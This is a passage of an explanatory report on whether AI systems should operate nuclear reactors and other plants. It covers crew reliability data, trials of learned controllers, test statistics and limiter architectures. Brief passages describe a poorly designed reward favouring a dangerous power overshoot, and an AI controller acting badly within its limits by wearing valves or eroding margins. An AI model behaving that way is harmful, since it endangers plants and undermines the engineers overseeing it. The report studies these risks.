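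which keeps the answer below 1. For a diagnosis, the method uses a factor of 50 for misleading instruments, 20 for incomplete procedures and 10 for inadequate training. All three applied at Three Mile Island, so M is 10,000 and P is 0.99. Almost any crew would have been expected to fail. But these factors are easy to choose after an accident, and an analyst in 1978 might not have recognised that the lamp was misleading.

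The International HRA Empirical Study compared such predictions with what crews did in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each dealt with two versions of a steam generator tube rupture. In the simple version, 13 of the 14 isolated the damaged steam generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a broken steam line hid the usual signs, and only seven did so within 25 minutes. The fastest took about 20 minutes and the slowest about 45, although all the crews had similar training.

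Another part of the study closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stayed partly open after the crews tried to close it. When the display wrongly showed the relief valve as closed, none of seven crews closed the block valve within the five minutes allowed, whereas all seven did when the display correctly showed it as open. The numbers are small and five minutes is a short time, but the result suggests that a false indication can mislead nearly every crew, regardless of skill.

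The predictions were less consistent than the crews' performance, and teams of analysts often gave probabilities for the same action that differed by a factor of ten or more. Human reliability analysis (HRA) can help a plant owner find tasks that need a better display or more practice. But its figures are too uncertain to show that an AI system with a measured error rate of, say, 1 in 500 is safer than a crew.

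### Recoveries that nobody counts

Real plants keep much better records of failures than of successes. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report on the accident, drew on alarm printouts, recorder charts and the operators' logbooks and memos. An operator who notices a drifting level and corrects it before the reactor trips might leave one line in a log, or nothing.

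Suppose crews handle 990 of 1,000 difficult situations well. If investigators write reports on all ten failures but on only 2% of the successes, there will be ten reports of failure and about 20 of success. Anyone who relied on the reports would think crews failed a third of the time, when the true figure was 1%.

Some mistakes also go unrecorded, which makes crews look better than they are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that pressing the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse would have had no significant effect if the equipment had worked. In that case, nobody would have sent a team to investigate, and the mistake might have gone unreported. Nobody knows how many recoveries or harmless mistakes are missing from the record, so we can't simply assume that crews do better than it suggests.

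Percentages of events due to human error have the same weakness. An analysis of South Korean operating records attributed 14% of unplanned reactor trips over a recent decade to human error. This figure leaves out the trips that operators prevented and does not measure how well they responded to the trips that did happen. It can also rise even if people make no more errors. If people cause 14 of 100 trips and better equipment halves the other 86, the human share rises to about 25%.

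The share of failures linked to human error also depends on how the term is defined. Some studies link more than 80% of failures in the chemical and petrochemical industries to human error, nearly six times the Korean share. A broad definition can include a pump that fails because a mechanic assembled it badly or a designer chose the wrong part. The two figures also count different kinds of event, so the gap does not mean that chemical workers are six times as careless.

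Even a recovery that investigators record may not help the next crew. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, and one of the company's engineers warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. The Three Mile Island accident happened 18 months after the Davis-Besse event, and the President's Commission found that in the meantime no one had told other plant owners what their operators should do.

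Plant staff can also record an equipment fault without fixing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description and Analysis* describes how an auxiliary feedwater pump at Davis-Besse became unavailable in January 1985 when it switched to a different water supply. The same pump switched supplies again during the emergency in June.

Simulator trials avoid much of this problem because researchers can count every attempt, including the successful ones. Plant owners could also ask crews to report disturbances they had corrected, without blaming them for any mistakes. The reports would be incomplete, but they would show which situations crews handle often and well.

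### Would an AI system have done better?

None of the four plants used AI to control its reactors, so the cases cannot show how an AI system would have performed. At Three Mile Island, simpler automation started the injection pumps, which would have protected the core if the operators had let them run. This is a good reason to make operators slow to override a protection system, but it does not follow that a learned system should replace the operators. An AI model trained on the simulator of the time could have learned the same false rule about the pressuriser level.

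A modern model might do better, particularly if it checked whether the readings agreed with the physics. Developers could test one on data from the accident, because Babcock & Wilcox had fitted a special recorder to Unit 2 during start-up and never removed it. But the developers would already know what had gone wrong and could design the model to detect it.

At Davis-Besse, software might have prevented the wrong buttons from taking effect or warned the supervisor that the steam generators were dry, but it could not have opened the steam valves, which someone had to turn by hand. At Daiichi Unit 1, an AI system would have lost the same readings as the crew, and perhaps its own power. Automatic logic there made matters worse by closing the condenser valves when the power failed.

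The recoveries at Davis-Besse and Daini are therefore better evidence for keeping skilled people at a plant than for having them make every decision in the control room. A machine might diagnose a fault sooner than a crew but still depend on people to reach a locked room or lay a cable. Those people would need regular practice with the equipment at full pressure, especially if they used to learn it through work that automation had taken over.

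## Why do some engineers want AI to operate plants, and what have AI controllers shown?

Most arguments for letting AI operate a plant are about routine operation, not emergencies like those at Davis-Besse and Fukushima. Supporters want controllers that match a reactor's power to demand, never get tired and let fewer people run more plants. Developers have tried machine-learning controllers in simulators, on a research reactor and in a working chemical plant.

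### The case for delegation

As wind and solar output varies, other power stations on the grid have to raise and lower theirs, which engineers call load-following. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to look for new ways of controlling reactors in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*. The control rods in a pressurised-water reactor already respond automatically to a change at the turbine, but operators may still have to decide when to add boric acid to the coolant or dilute it.

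*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) describes a controller that would make those boron adjustments. They are hard to time because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Fission produces a little xenon directly, but most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours. In simplified form, the amount of xenon X changes at the rate

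dX/dt = a × P + λ_I × I − (λ_X + b × P) × X

P is the reactor's power, I is the amount of iodine, and λ_I and λ_X are the rates at which iodine and xenon decay. The constants a and b describe how fast fission produces xenon and how fast neutrons destroy it. When power falls, neutrons immediately destroy less xenon, but iodine left over from the higher power keeps decaying into xenon. The xenon builds up for several hours and pushes the power down, then declines and lets the power rise again. An operator changing the boron therefore has to allow for how the xenon level will change later.

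Supporters also argue that AI is fast, mainly compared with other software, since protection systems already act faster than any crew. An established method called model predictive control uses a model of the plant to calculate the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one and repeats the calculation. Lee and colleagues say the calculation can take minutes to hours with a detailed reactor model, whereas their trained network proposes an action in milliseconds. An operator could use such a network to compare dozens of ways to change power and still make the choice themselves.

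Consistency is a stronger argument for AI control. In the Halden simulator study, the slowest crew took more than twice as long as the fastest to isolate the same damaged steam generator. A neural network that is no longer being trained gives the same output for the same readings at 4 a.m. as at noon. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control equipment, claims that its AI reduced operators' workload and mental stress at a chemical plant and helped prevent human error. However, a flaw in a controller used at ten plants affects all of them, whereas ten separate crews are less likely to make the same mistake.

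Staffing costs matter most for very small reactors. Suppose one control-room post costs $1 million a year, because it takes about five people to fill it day and night. If the plant runs 90% of the time, the post adds about 13 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour in a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $25 in a 5-megawatt microreactor. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) argues that autonomous control would reduce the staff needed on site and make it practical to put microreactors in remote places. A reactor that powered a spacecraft would have to run with nobody there, as the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) points out.

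The US Department of Energy (DOE) has adopted the economic argument. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports a goal of cutting reactors' operating costs by more than half, with people still "in the loop". *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOEs Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, 2026) lists a programme to automate monitoring, diagnosis and control and to reduce staffing "while preserving safety and human oversight". Vilim is the Argonne researcher who earlier advised developers to leave operational safety for last. An AI controller could provide only part of the saving, because plants also employ mechanics, engineers and guards.

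Officials have described the human role differently, even for a single project. Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, will receive $60 million over three years to use AI to design, build and operate reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Power Magazine reports that the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress that AI systems would operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention". But the laboratory describes the operating software as a tool that detects anomalies and recommends actions under human oversight. On the NRC's scale, Wagner's description suggests Level 3 or 4, and the laboratory's suggests Level 2.

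### Where the 5% figure comes from

On December 3, 2025, Rian Bahran, the DOE's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke in Vienna at an IAEA symposium on AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that one of his slides gave an estimate of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". The French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported the figure but left out "during normal operations", so it seemed to cover accidents as well.

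Even in the original wording, it is unclear what the 5% is a share of. If it means control actions, a pressurised-water reactor might already come close, because automatic loops make most routine adjustments. Reaching 5% of working hours, however, would require a huge cut in staff. The figure was a projection. In the talk, Bahran described advisory software that would interpret plant data, detect small deviations and recommend action.

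Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the slides showed a deliberate move away from human control, which she called unheard of for AI in other safety-critical systems. Driverless taxis are a counterexample, though a taxi can pull over and stop, while a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people could lose the know-how to act when needed. The second worry applies even if the AI works well, because operators who rarely intervene in normal running get little practice for an accident. At the same event, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

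### How a reinforcement-learning controller works

Developers can train a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulation of the Holos-Quad, a microreactor design that would fit in a shipping container. Eight drums surround its core, each with a layer of neutron-absorbing boron carbide on one side. The reactor's power falls when that side turns towards the core and rises when it turns away.

To train a controller for the drums, developers have to define three things:

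- The state is the information that the controller receives, such as the present power, the target power and the angle of the drums.
- The action is what the controller can do at each step, such as turning the drums by a few degrees.
- The reward is a number that scores the result of each step.

The simulator calculates how the reactor responds. Tunkle and colleagues use this approximation for the effect of one drum on reactivity:

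ρ(θ) = (ρ_max / 2) × (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the drum's angle, from 0° with the absorber facing the core to 180° with it facing away, and ρ_max is the most reactivity that the drum can add. One degree of rotation changes reactivity nearly six times as much at 90° as at 10°, so a controller has to learn to make smaller moves in the middle of the range.

A simple reward for following demand could be

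r = −|P − P_target| − c × |Δθ|

The first term penalises the gap between actual and target power, and the second penalises drum movement. Developers choose c. If it is too small, the drums may move constantly and wear out, and if it is too large, the reactor responds slowly.

At first the controller's moves are more or less random. After many simulated runs, the training program adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to choose actions that led to a high total reward. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

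G = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and one step per second, a reward five minutes away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. A controller trained this way would gain almost nothing by preparing for xenon that builds up hours later.

A poorly chosen reward can also favour dangerous behaviour. If a five-minute run is scored only on its average power error, a controller that overshoots by 20% for three seconds and is otherwise perfect has an average error of 0.2%. It would score better than one that stays a harmless 0.3% off target throughout, even though the overshoot might trip the reactor. Squaring the errors before averaging them would reverse the ranking, and a fixed limit on power could rule out the overshoot. Takamitsu Matsubara is a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed an algorithm with Yokogawa. He calls the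 design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning.

After training, developers can keep the network's weights fixed and restrict what it can do to the plant. One way to restrict it is to use it as a supervisory controller, which sets targets for conventional controllers and leaves the detailed movements to them. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), three conventional controllers regulate the reactor's power and the temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet.

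Chatzidakis (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Rules first limit the available actions, and a network forecasts what each remaining action would do. Another program scores the forecasts and picks the best action that would not break a safety constraint. This protects the reactor only if the forecasts are right, and Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such systems perform.

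Some developers train a network to copy another controller instead. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) does this for load-following, using the decisions of a slower program that calculates the best action. Copying a program avoids one problem with copying operators, because developers can record everything the program used to make its decision. But the paper acknowledges that safety guarantees for the resulting network are difficult to derive from statistical theory.

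### Microreactors in simulation

Tunkle and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory, trained reinforcement-learning controllers on a simulated Holos-Quad. They compared them with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, the industry standard. A PID controller calculates its action u from the error e, which is the difference between target and actual power:

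u = K_p × e + K_i × ∫e dt + K_d × de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three K values. They can read and check every part of the formula, which is impractical with a neural network.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning followed demand more accurately than a PID controller in short transients. In 300-minute runs, when xenon had a large effect, the PID controller was more accurate, but the learned controller still stayed within 1% of the target despite having trained only on short runs. This suggests that learned controllers may cope with unfamiliar conditions, but the simulated reactor obeyed the same equations in the long runs as in training, and a real reactor might not.

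When the researchers also added random noise to the power measurements, the learned controllers made smaller errors than PID and moved the drums less, though random noise is an easier problem than a drifting sensor. The University of Michigan puts the reduction in control cost at "up to 150%", which cannot be literally true because a reduction cannot exceed 100%. It may mean that PID used up to two and a half times as much effort as the learned controllers.

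In another version, eight separate controllers each turned one drum. They trained at least twice as fast as a single controller and were only slightly less accurate. They also learned to move the drums independently while keeping the reactor symmetrical, which a single controller could not learn. However, the simulation treated the core as a single point, so it could not show whether a badly placed drum would overheat one side, which is one of the main risks of moving drums separately.

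Microreactors may not need AI to follow demand automatically. The University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) describes a physics-based algorithm that adjusted power with an error of 0.234% in detailed simulations and stayed within its safety constraints. This error is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, because the two used different simulations. But the Michigan result weakens the case for using AI in particular to save on staff, because a plant owner could get the same saving from a controller that is easier to check.

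### A language model that moves control rods

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to write control-rod commands. It had 360 million parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than commercial chatbots have. Training took six hours on one gaming graphics card.

The model received the starting power and the target power of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. It output six numbers, which set the final position, starting time and speed of each of two groups of rods. The researchers first taught it what valid commands look like, then which commands produce which changes in power. They ran each command in the simulator and compared the final power with the target. They ran 2,000 new tests on every version of the model.

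| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The improvement is large, and it came from simulated data, which developers can produce cheaply. But the task was much simpler than operating a reactor. The model gave one command and received no readings while the power changed, so it could not correct a mistake. Lee and colleagues call their tests "closed-loop" because the simulator carries out the command, but the term usually means that a controller uses readings to adjust its commands.

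The comparison with conventional control was weak for the same reason. Two simple formulas that also gave a single command came within 5% of the target in 40.7% and 75.8% of tests. A real PID controller would keep correcting the power until it reached the target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas do not represent good modern practice.

The best version of the model missed by more than 5% in 53 of the 2,000 tests, and all of these misses came when the requested change in power was under 10%. It succeeded in only 86% of changes of that size. The 5% criterion is also lenient for small changes, because a controller that left the rods alone would pass if the task was to raise power by 4%. How often the model came within 1% is therefore a better measure of whether it had learned to control power.

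The controller's precision fell when the researchers varied the task. In all the main tests, the rods started in the same positions. Another version, trained on two starting arrangements, came within 1% of the target in 67.3% of tests with one and 58.4% with the other. It had the same total number of training scenarios, so fewer for each arrangement. When the researchers instead allowed anywhere from 60 to 100 seconds for the change, only 22.4% of results were within 1%. A controller in a plant would need to handle both kinds of variation, along with many others.

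None of the tests included failed sensors, worn equipment or abnormal plant conditions. Lee and colleagues say their results do not show that the model would be safe in a real plant, and they propose using it only as one part of a larger system with independent checks.

### A real reactor controlled from another state

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a test that the laboratory ran with Purdue and the University of Illinois on PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. The system linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. It calculated instructions for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor in real time.

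The team first adjusted the power with an automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model. The system made small adjustments to hold the power steady, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety systems remained in full control throughout and could override the instructions. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives a similar account.

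This was closed-loop control of a real chain reaction, not a simulation, and it shows that the equipment and network connections can work together. It is much weaker evidence that the learned model was useful, because conventional automatic controllers also hold reactors steady. The laboratory's announcement gives no duration, error figures or comparison of the learned model with the simpler loop before it. It also mentions no test with a failed sensor or lost connection.

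A remotely operated microreactor would need good solutions to both problems. If the connection failed, the rod could stay where it was or a local controller could take over, and the safer choice would depend on what the reactor was doing. Chatzidakis and his colleagues have included network delays and hostile messages in their models of PUR-1. They have also tested their semi-autonomous system with noisy readings and with slightly falsified ones.

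### A fusion experiment that changed conditions

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a test of a learned controller against PID on a fusion machine in China. A tokamak holds hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field, and the controller has to stop the plasma from drifting up or down. In seven pulses, PID controlled the plasma's position for 100 milliseconds, then the learned controller took over for the next 100.

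Both controllers kept the position error to a few millimetres, and the learned one used less voltage. It always ran second, however, so differences between the earlier and later parts of the pulse could explain some of the reduction. More importantly, the learned controller became clearly less accurate near the end of one pulse, when the plasma current was falling, because its weights were fixed and conditions had changed. The researchers conclude that it will need a more robust design or a way to adapt.

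The change was a planned part of the pulse. Similar changes could occur when a reactor starts up or shuts down, so developers should test controllers during those stages separately from steady running.

### Two valves in a chemical plant

The longest trial took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa's AI controls a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column needs a steady liquid level and the right mix of waste heat and steam, a mix that depends partly on the weather.

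Conventional controllers had not managed this well, so experienced operators adjusted two valves by hand and often had to intervene. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies moved to AI control in stages. They first trained the controller on a simulator. Operators then entered its suggested valve settings themselves, so that staff could check and improve the controller. The AI moved the valves directly only after that stage.

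Yokogawa's AI controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for 35 consecutive days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. ENEOS Materials then adopted the controller for regular use. According to Yokogawa (2022), the algorithm behind it can produce a robust controller after relatively few learning trials, even with many sensors and valves.

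Yokogawa reports that the AI kept the level stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, eliminated substandard product and used 40% less steam than manual control. These are the companies' own figures, and the trial had no independent evaluation or parallel column under manual control. The companies announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, but they later reported that a new, more stable version started after the shutdown. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a controller can cope with altered equipment without retraining.

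The plant had separate safety equipment that would act if the process became dangerous, and operators could switch off the AI and return to the ordinary control system. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. They later became comfortable with it and said they could learn from its moves.

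This is the best evidence here that a machine can take over a task that depended on operators' judgement. Nobody had to spell out that judgement, because the AI learned from a simulator which valve movements worked. But the task suited machine learning unusually well. The level responds to the valves, so the controller gets regular feedback, and an operator can return to manual control if the controller performs badly. The task is much more like controlling feedwater during reactor start-up than diagnosing a rare accident. A year of good performance is also weak evidence of how the controller would handle faults that might occur once in several decades.

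ENEOS Materials was also interested because experienced staff who helped to keep plants safe were retiring, according to Masataka Masutani, who led its production technology division. An AI controller could cover some of their routine work, but the plant would still need people who could run the column by hand if they had to switch the AI off.

In electricity, the closest result to AI control of the grid comes from power stations. Tunkle and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning system that learned from old operating records and was used at four coal-fired plants to make combustion more efficient. They describe it only briefly and don't say how long it ran or what fallback it had. Better combustion in a boiler is also weak evidence of how AI would handle a grid disturbance, when operators may have to redirect power across many lines or disconnect customers.

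### What each trial tested

The trials on real equipment all gave the AI a narrow task, and other systems could take over or limit any harm. This is a sensible way to start, but it means the good results came from the whole arrangement, including the protections and the people nearby, not just the learned controller.

| Trial | What the AI controlled | For how long | Protections | Did it meet a rare fault? |
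|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan microreactor, Tunkle and colleagues | Drums in a simulated reactor | Up to 300 simulated minutes per run | Simulation only | No; the researchers added random measurement noise |
| 360-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues | One rod command per test in a simulated reactor | 2,000 separate tests for each version | Simulation only | No |
| PUR-1, Idaho National Laboratory | One auxiliary rod in a low-power research reactor | Not stated | The reactor's own safety systems could override the AI | None reported |
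| EXL-50U tokamak | Vertical position of the plasma | 100 milliseconds in each of the seven compared pulses | A conventional controller ran the earlier part of those pulses | No, but accuracy fell during a planned change |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant, Yokogawa | Two valves on one distillation column | 35 days, then almost a year in all, followed by regular use | Separate safety equipment; operators could return to ordinary control | None reported |

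## How could anyone show that an AI controller is safe enough?

Yokogawa's controller ran a distillation column for most of a year, with separate safety equipment in place and operators able to take over. Before using a similar controller for a job that matters to safety in a nuclear plant, the owner would have to estimate how often it might fail and show what would happen when it did. Owners do this in a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

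A safety case usually covers only a narrow, stated use. For example, a safety case for an AI system that controls feedwater between 50% and 100% power does not cover start-up, when the water level can move the wrong way and the flow measurements are poor. The safety case also has to remain valid as the plant ages and the controller changes.

The right measure of failure depends on the system's job, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers use its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For a controller that adjusts valves continuously, a failure rate per hour makes more sense.

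### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails on demand with probability p, and each test is an independent demand of the kind it will meet in the plant. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula to find the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

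To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a system as bad as p would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The number of tests is therefore roughly 3/p.

| Probability of failure to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time on one simulator, at an hour per test |
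|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 340 years |

Thirty thousand simulated tests are feasible, because a hundred copies of the simulator could run them in less than two weeks. A target of 1 in 10,000 is also about the best figure the UK nuclear industry would let anyone assume for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which designers who needed a better figure had to add separate safety equipment.

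The 95% means that a controller with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass all the tests one time in 20. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the controller is safe. The one-in-20 chance of passing matters for AI because developers often train many versions of a controller. If they tested 20 versions that all had this failure probability but different faults, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

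If the controller fails one test and the developers leave it unchanged, the total number of tests needed to support the same claim rises to about 47,000, with no second failure allowed.

For continuous control, Littlewood and Strigini consider testers who know nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

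t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A year without failure gives even odds of a second year without one, and only about a 3% chance of 30 more. Aviation sets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

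Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore warns that where it can be measured, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Tests that do not match the plant

Successful tests support a claim about the plant only if they resemble what happens there. Suppose that 1% of real demands involve a condition missing from the simulator, such as a slowly drifting sensor, and that the controller fails in half of these. Even if it never fails in any other condition, its true probability of failure is

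0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 1 in 200. It could pass 30,000 simulated tests, or 30 million, and still be 50 times worse than the 1 in 10,000 that the owner claimed. If the controller always failed in the missing conditions, the owner would have to show that they made up less than 1 in 10,000 of real demands. A plant with a few demands a year could never learn that from its own records.

The tests also have to be independent. Thirty thousand runs of the same 20 pipe breaks, with slightly different noise in the readings, provide much less evidence than 30,000 different events. Someone also has to decide whether the controller responded correctly in each test, which Butler and Finelli point out can take longer than the test itself. It is easy to check whether a pump started, but harder to judge whether one of several reasonable valve settings was a mistake.

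Retraining causes a different problem, because the existing evidence applies only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault in a program can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, so engineers cannot confine their checks to the part that changed.

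If plant owners freeze the model, it gradually stops matching the plant as pumps wear and staff replace equipment, but if they retrain it, they have to repeat the tests. A fast simulator makes the tests quick to repeat, but developers need new test cases each time, because reusing the same ones may produce a model that suits those cases in particular.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. The testing needed to reach each average was 22 times as long as the average itself in the first case and about 70 times as long in the second. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

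Besides test results, an owner can offer a developer's good record as evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little this adds when the record is short. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a design has a certain property, but the proof applies to their description of the plant, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest improvement.

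Some of the argument will therefore rest on expert judgement, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An expert's remaining doubt can matter more than the claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. It might then fail every time, so the expert could not rule out an overall failure probability of about 1%.

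### Letting a simpler system set the limits

Instead of proving that an AI controller almost never makes a mistake, engineers can try to make its mistakes harmless. They let it act only inside limits enforced by a simpler system that they can verify, much as PUR-1's own safety systems could override the instructions from Idaho. For an AI controller that sets the flow of feedwater to a steam generator, the arrangement might work like this:

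1. The AI reads the instruments and proposes a new valve position.
2. A limiter with fixed logic compares the proposal with the position that a conventional controller would choose. It rejects any difference of more than 10 percentage points, and any movement faster than 2 points a minute.
3. If the limiter rejects the proposal, the valve follows the conventional controller.
4. If the water level leaves a set band, the conventional controller takes over completely.
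5. If the level reaches the trip limit, the separate protection system shuts the reactor down.

The limiter might need only a few dozen lines of logic, so engineers could test it above and below every limit. They would not have to understand why the AI proposed a bad setting, because the limiter would reject any value outside the range, whether the cause was an unfamiliar transient or a flaw in the training.

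*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), favours using conventional systems to limit what goes into and comes out of an AI component. It suggests that engineers may then be able to trust the whole arrangement without having to trust the component. It also notes that the simplest suitable technology is usually the easiest to analyse, so AI may be the wrong choice altogether.

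The limits have to leave the conventional controller enough time to take over. If the level can fall by half a percentage point a second and that controller needs 20 seconds to stop the fall, it must take over at least 10 points above the trip limit. A wider margin is safer, but it gives the AI less room to do better than the conventional controller.

Separating the two jobs can also reduce the evidence that the owner needs, which is the subject of *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous action on 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers also judge that there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the limiter contains any fault at all that could let such an action through. The chance that a dangerous action reaches the plant on a particular demand is then no more than

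1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

About 3,000 representative tests could support the first figure, whereas testing the whole system as one unit would take about 300,000. The second figure is a judgement about whether a small program is completely correct, which engineers can support with proofs and exhaustive tests. The calculation leaves out hardware failures, and it works only if the limiter is simple enough to have a good chance of being completely correct.

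A second AI model would be a poor substitute for the limiter. If two models each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. But if the second model also fails on a tenth of the demands that the first fails on, both fail on 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Two networks trained on the same simulator would probably share even more of their mistakes.

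A separate limiter is also safer than relying on limits that a model has only learned in training, because training cannot guarantee that the model will stay within them in new conditions.

### What the limits leave open

The AI can still act badly within the limits. It could wear out the feedwater valve by moving it back and forth all day, slowly enough to stay within the limiter's bounds. It could also hold the water level close to the edge of its band, leaving less margin for the next disturbance. Many small steps, each acceptable, may add up to an unwanted dilution of the boric acid, so the limiter would have to keep a running total.

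A fixed limit may also be wrong for some operating conditions. A valve position that suits full power could flood a steam generator during start-up. Engineers can make the limits depend on the state of the plant, but the limiter then needs more measurements and logic, which makes it harder to verify. If the limiter relies on the same level sensor as the AI, one false reading can cause errors in both.

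Needless shutdowns are another cost. Each time the AI pushes the plant to a trip limit, the owner loses electricity and relies on the protection system once more. The expected frequency of an event in which protection fails is

demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a protection system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and a plant needs it once every two years, the plant can expect it to fail when needed about once in 20,000 years. If a poor AI controller raises the number of demands to two a year, the figure becomes once in 5,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. Repeated trips also cause wear to the equipment.

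An AI can have this effect without controlling anything. The three regulators give the example of a system that analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine might then trip more often, and some of those trips would shut down the reactor. An owner could overlook this risk if they classed the system as unimportant to safety because it only read turbine records.

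Limits work least well when doing nothing is dangerous. A limiter can block a bad action but cannot take a necessary one that the AI has missed. On an electricity grid, it could block an instruction to disconnect a line when doing so was the only way to save the rest of the network. The regulators accept that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that an owner would find it very hard to justify AI where those consequences were severe.

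### What regulators ask for

The three regulators' paper sets out principles, not requirements, and acceptance by one regulator does not bind the others. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the system has. People have time to check the output of AI that helps to design or maintain a safety system, but an error they miss could be serious. They may not have time to check when AI runs a control or protection algorithm, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failure.

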